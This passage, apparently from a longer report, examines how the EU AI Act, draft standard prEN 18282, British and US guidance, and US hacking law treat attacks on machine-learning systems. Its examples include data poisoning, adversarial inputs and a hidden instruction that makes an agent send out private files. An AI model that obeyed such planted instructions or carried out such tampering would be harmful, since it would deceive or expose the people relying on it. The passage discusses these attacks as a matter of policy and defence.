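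For the third duty, the Act lists data poisoning, poisoning of ready-made components such as a pretrained model, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. Providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks, but only "where appropriate". The list does not mention prompt injection, although a hidden instruction in a letter could count as an input designed to cause the model to make a mistake. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is also unclear. The duty presumably covers a claimant, even though claimants have permission to fill in the form, because adversarial examples are on the list and people often submit them through the ordinary interface. It is harder to read the duty as covering a dishonest employee, who is not a third party.

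Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to declare a figure only for accuracy. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must also describe the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, but the provider chooses the test. A provider that tried only weak attacks could truthfully report that its system withstood them.

Fairness is mostly covered outside Article 15, which mentions bias only for systems that keep learning after release, where biased outputs could become later training data. Article 10 requires providers to look for bias in their datasets. Neither article explicitly requires anyone to measure the fairness gap under attack. That gap widened in the office's invented evasion test, but a provider could prepare separate files on bias and security without recording the result in either.

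### Which systems, and from when?

The Act has two main groups of high-risk systems. The first group is stand-alone systems in sensitive fields. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among these fields. The benefits office's model probably belongs to this group. The second group is AI built into products that already have EU safety rules.

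Content filters, recommenders and search assistants are not on the list of sensitive fields, so Article 15 would probably not have applied to Tay or to the DuckDuckGo feature that displayed a false claim that the president had died of rabies. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to carry out adversarial testing, but a search company does not take on that duty merely by building on someone else's model.

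The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but weeks before that date the EU postponed them through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The regulation attributes the delay to late standards and to member states that were slow to set up enforcement authorities.

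A provider that has lawfully put one unit of a system into service before the deadline can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The recital that explains this exemption does not mention retraining, so a provider might argue that a model retrained every month on new claims still has its old design, even though retraining is when poisoned records get in. The exemption is narrower for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 under the Act as adopted in 2024.

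The Omnibus also repeats a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. A high-risk system that meets that law's requirements counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity duty, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers that duty. The system must still meet the duties on accuracy and robustness.

### The missing standards

Providers can't tell exactly what words like "appropriate" require, and European standards are supposed to supply the detail. The standards are voluntary, but following one can make it much easier to show compliance. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard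 covers.

The standard for Article 15's cybersecurity duty is still a draft. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are developing it together as *Artificial intelligence* (2026), numbered prEN 18282. Under the draft, a provider describes the system's setting, identifies its vulnerabilities and the likely threats, and then chooses measures against each kind of attack. Its clauses cover testing resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, what testers assume the attacker knows, red teaming, and acceptance criteria. According to its scope, the standard will also provide objective criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate.

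The draft states that it does not guarantee protection against all attacks. If a technique is "not reasonably attainable" for a provider, the provider can use another measure as long as it justifies the choice in its documentation. This flexibility is sensible because nobody has a certificate for most of the systems the Act covers. It also means that two providers could follow the standard and have very different levels of protection.

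Some of the draft's definitions are broader than those most researchers use. Data poisoning includes tampering with material that a system retrieves while answering, so the false rabies story would count as poisoning even if no model trained on it. An adversarial example requires a small change to a normal input, but "model evasion" has no limit on the size of the change and could cover a deepfake made from a stolen photograph. The draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection, which Article 15 does not name. Like the Act, it separates security from fairness, leaving data governance and fundamental rights to other rules.

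Public consultation on the draft ran until 15 July 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from DIN, Germany's standards body. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists a quality management standard as published and prEN 18282 as still in development.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on a standard if the consultation goes well, and to deal with any comments in the next version (*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A standard could therefore be published with a gap in its poisoning tests even if a researcher had spotted the gap in the draft. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

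Standards for the other two duties, accuracy and robustness, are further behind. In 2025 the plan was to cover both in a single document, listed in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Separate projects for each began on 4 August 2026, sixteen months before the first deadline. If the standards are late, providers will have to decide for themselves what level of accuracy and robustness is appropriate and defend that decision to a regulator.

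### Voluntary guidance in Britain and the United States

The British government published a Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. The voluntary code has 13 principles, covering everything from design to the disposal of old models and data. Several deal directly with tampering. Under these, developers should record where public training data came from, because they may discover poisoning only after training, if at all. They should also publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they release, and test systems before release, preferably with independent testers. The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for the AI Act, so EN 304 223 is not a substitute for prEN 18282.

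In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 is also voluntary. Organisations that follow it evaluate and document how secure and resilient their systems are, and decide for themselves how much risk to accept. In August 2025, NIST proposed sets of security controls for particular uses of AI, such as chatbots, predictive models and agents. These are more concrete than the framework and build on a catalogue of controls that federal agencies already have to use, so they could have more influence inside government.

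In May 2025, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published advice on AI data security with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends digital signatures, hashes and provenance records. It also warns about lapsed domains, which Carlini and colleagues showed an outsider could buy. These measures would not catch data that was false from the start.

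None of these British or American documents sets a minimum robust accuracy or a maximum attack success rate. This is reasonable, because a sensible threat model for a benefits office would be useless for a car. But the documents could require each organisation to state its own threat model and publish how its system performs under it. Without these disclosures, a buyer cannot compare two suppliers who both followed the guidance.

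### A workshop's advice, and what became of it

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports the conclusions of a workshop that Georgetown and Stanford universities held in July 2022 for security staff, researchers, lawyers and officials. Participants thought that existing security processes could handle AI flaws with some adjustment, but that these flaws might in important respects resemble algorithmic bias more than software bugs.

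A model's weakness to inputs chosen by an attacker is much like a fairness gap. Both come from the way an algorithm learned from its data, so nobody can find them by reading the code, and fixing either may mean retraining. People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Musser and colleagues give the example of someone whose sunglasses make face recognition harder, who could be attacking the system or just shading their eyes. But unlike a fairness gap, an attack involves an adversary who studies the developer's fix and looks for a way around it.

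The workshop's participants therefore wanted people who work on security to consult those who work on bias. The experiments by Chang and colleagues show a good reason to do so, because adding a fairness constraint made the model easier for an adversary to distort. Some researchers have combined the two subjects, but laws and standards mostly treat them separately. The AI Act covers them in different articles, and NIST's framework lists security and fairness as separate qualities of a trustworthy system.

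Other recommendations have seen more progress. Musser and colleagues criticised government guidance on AI security for being vague and naming no concrete countermeasures, but the 2025 advice on data is specific and does name them. They also wanted organisations to tell people when a high-risk system is being used to assess them. The AI Act will require this for many decisions about individuals once the postponed duties apply. There has been less progress on sharing information about attacks. The workshop found no trusted forum for it, and in 2026 Longpre and colleagues still found little evidence that developers pass reports of flaws to their rivals.

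The workshop did not call for a new US law on liability for vulnerable AI, because participants thought the subject too poorly understood. It did note that the Federal Trade Commission can already act against deceptive business practices, and that a company might be deceiving its customers if it advertises a model as robust despite foreseeable weaknesses. A supplier that offered accuracy on untampered inputs as proof of security would be an obvious candidate for such action. As of 2023, the Commission had brought no case on that basis.

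### Is fooling a model hacking?

Two parts of the main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, could apply to someone who tampers with a model. One forbids getting information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The other forbids intentionally causing damage without authorisation by knowingly sending a program, information, code or command.

On a narrow reading of anti-hacking law, most tampering is not hacking, because the tamperer uses only the access they are allowed. The Supreme Court leaned towards this reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not exceeded authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database even though he misused it. A fraudster who types a phrase into a public form is in a similar position.

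The broad reading relies on the second offence, which does not depend on entry. Musser and colleagues point out that "damage" includes any impairment to the integrity of data, a program or a system. Poisoning a model arguably impairs its integrity. The table applies both offences to some of the earlier cases. Its answers are arguments a lawyer could make, and few courts have had to consider them.

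| Act | Unauthorised access? | Damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Typing a phrase that gets a false claim approved | Unlikely, since the form is open to claimants | Weak case, since the model works as before |
| Filing false abuse reports until a filter blocks a rival | Unlikely | Stronger case, since the reports change the model |
| Publishing a false page that an assistant retrieves | Unlikely | Weak case, since the assistant fetched the page itself |
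| Hiding an instruction that makes an agent send out private files | Arguable, since a stranger is using the agent's permissions | Arguable |
| Putting stickers on a stop sign | No | Unlikely, since nobody sends the car anything |

The workshop advised against changing the law to settle the matter. A new crime of "AI hacking" could easily criminalise harmless behaviour, as critics say the existing law already does, and Musser and colleagues thought that other laws probably cover malicious attacks. The argument that other laws suffice is convincing for tampering that makes money. A false benefits claim is fraud whether it deceives a caseworker or a model, and in England the Fraud Act 2006 expressly covers false statements submitted to a machine. But the members of r/poisonai take nothing from anyone, so they may not be breaking any law unless a court accepts the broad reading of "damage".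 People will disagree about whether the law should cover what they do.

The same uncertainty affects researchers, because a law broad enough to cover every poisoner would also cover the people who test for poisoning. In 2022 the US Justice Department promised not to charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but this applies only to federal prosecutors. A company can still sue under the act, and states have their own hacking laws. The safest course is to get permission first, for example through an organisation's disclosure programme.

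Portugal changed its criminal law in December 2025 to protect researchers who look for security weaknesses. They commit no offence if they act in the public interest, report what they find promptly and take no more than their normal professional pay. They must not alter or delete data, so someone who tested a live system by feeding it poisoned records would probably still need the owner's consent.
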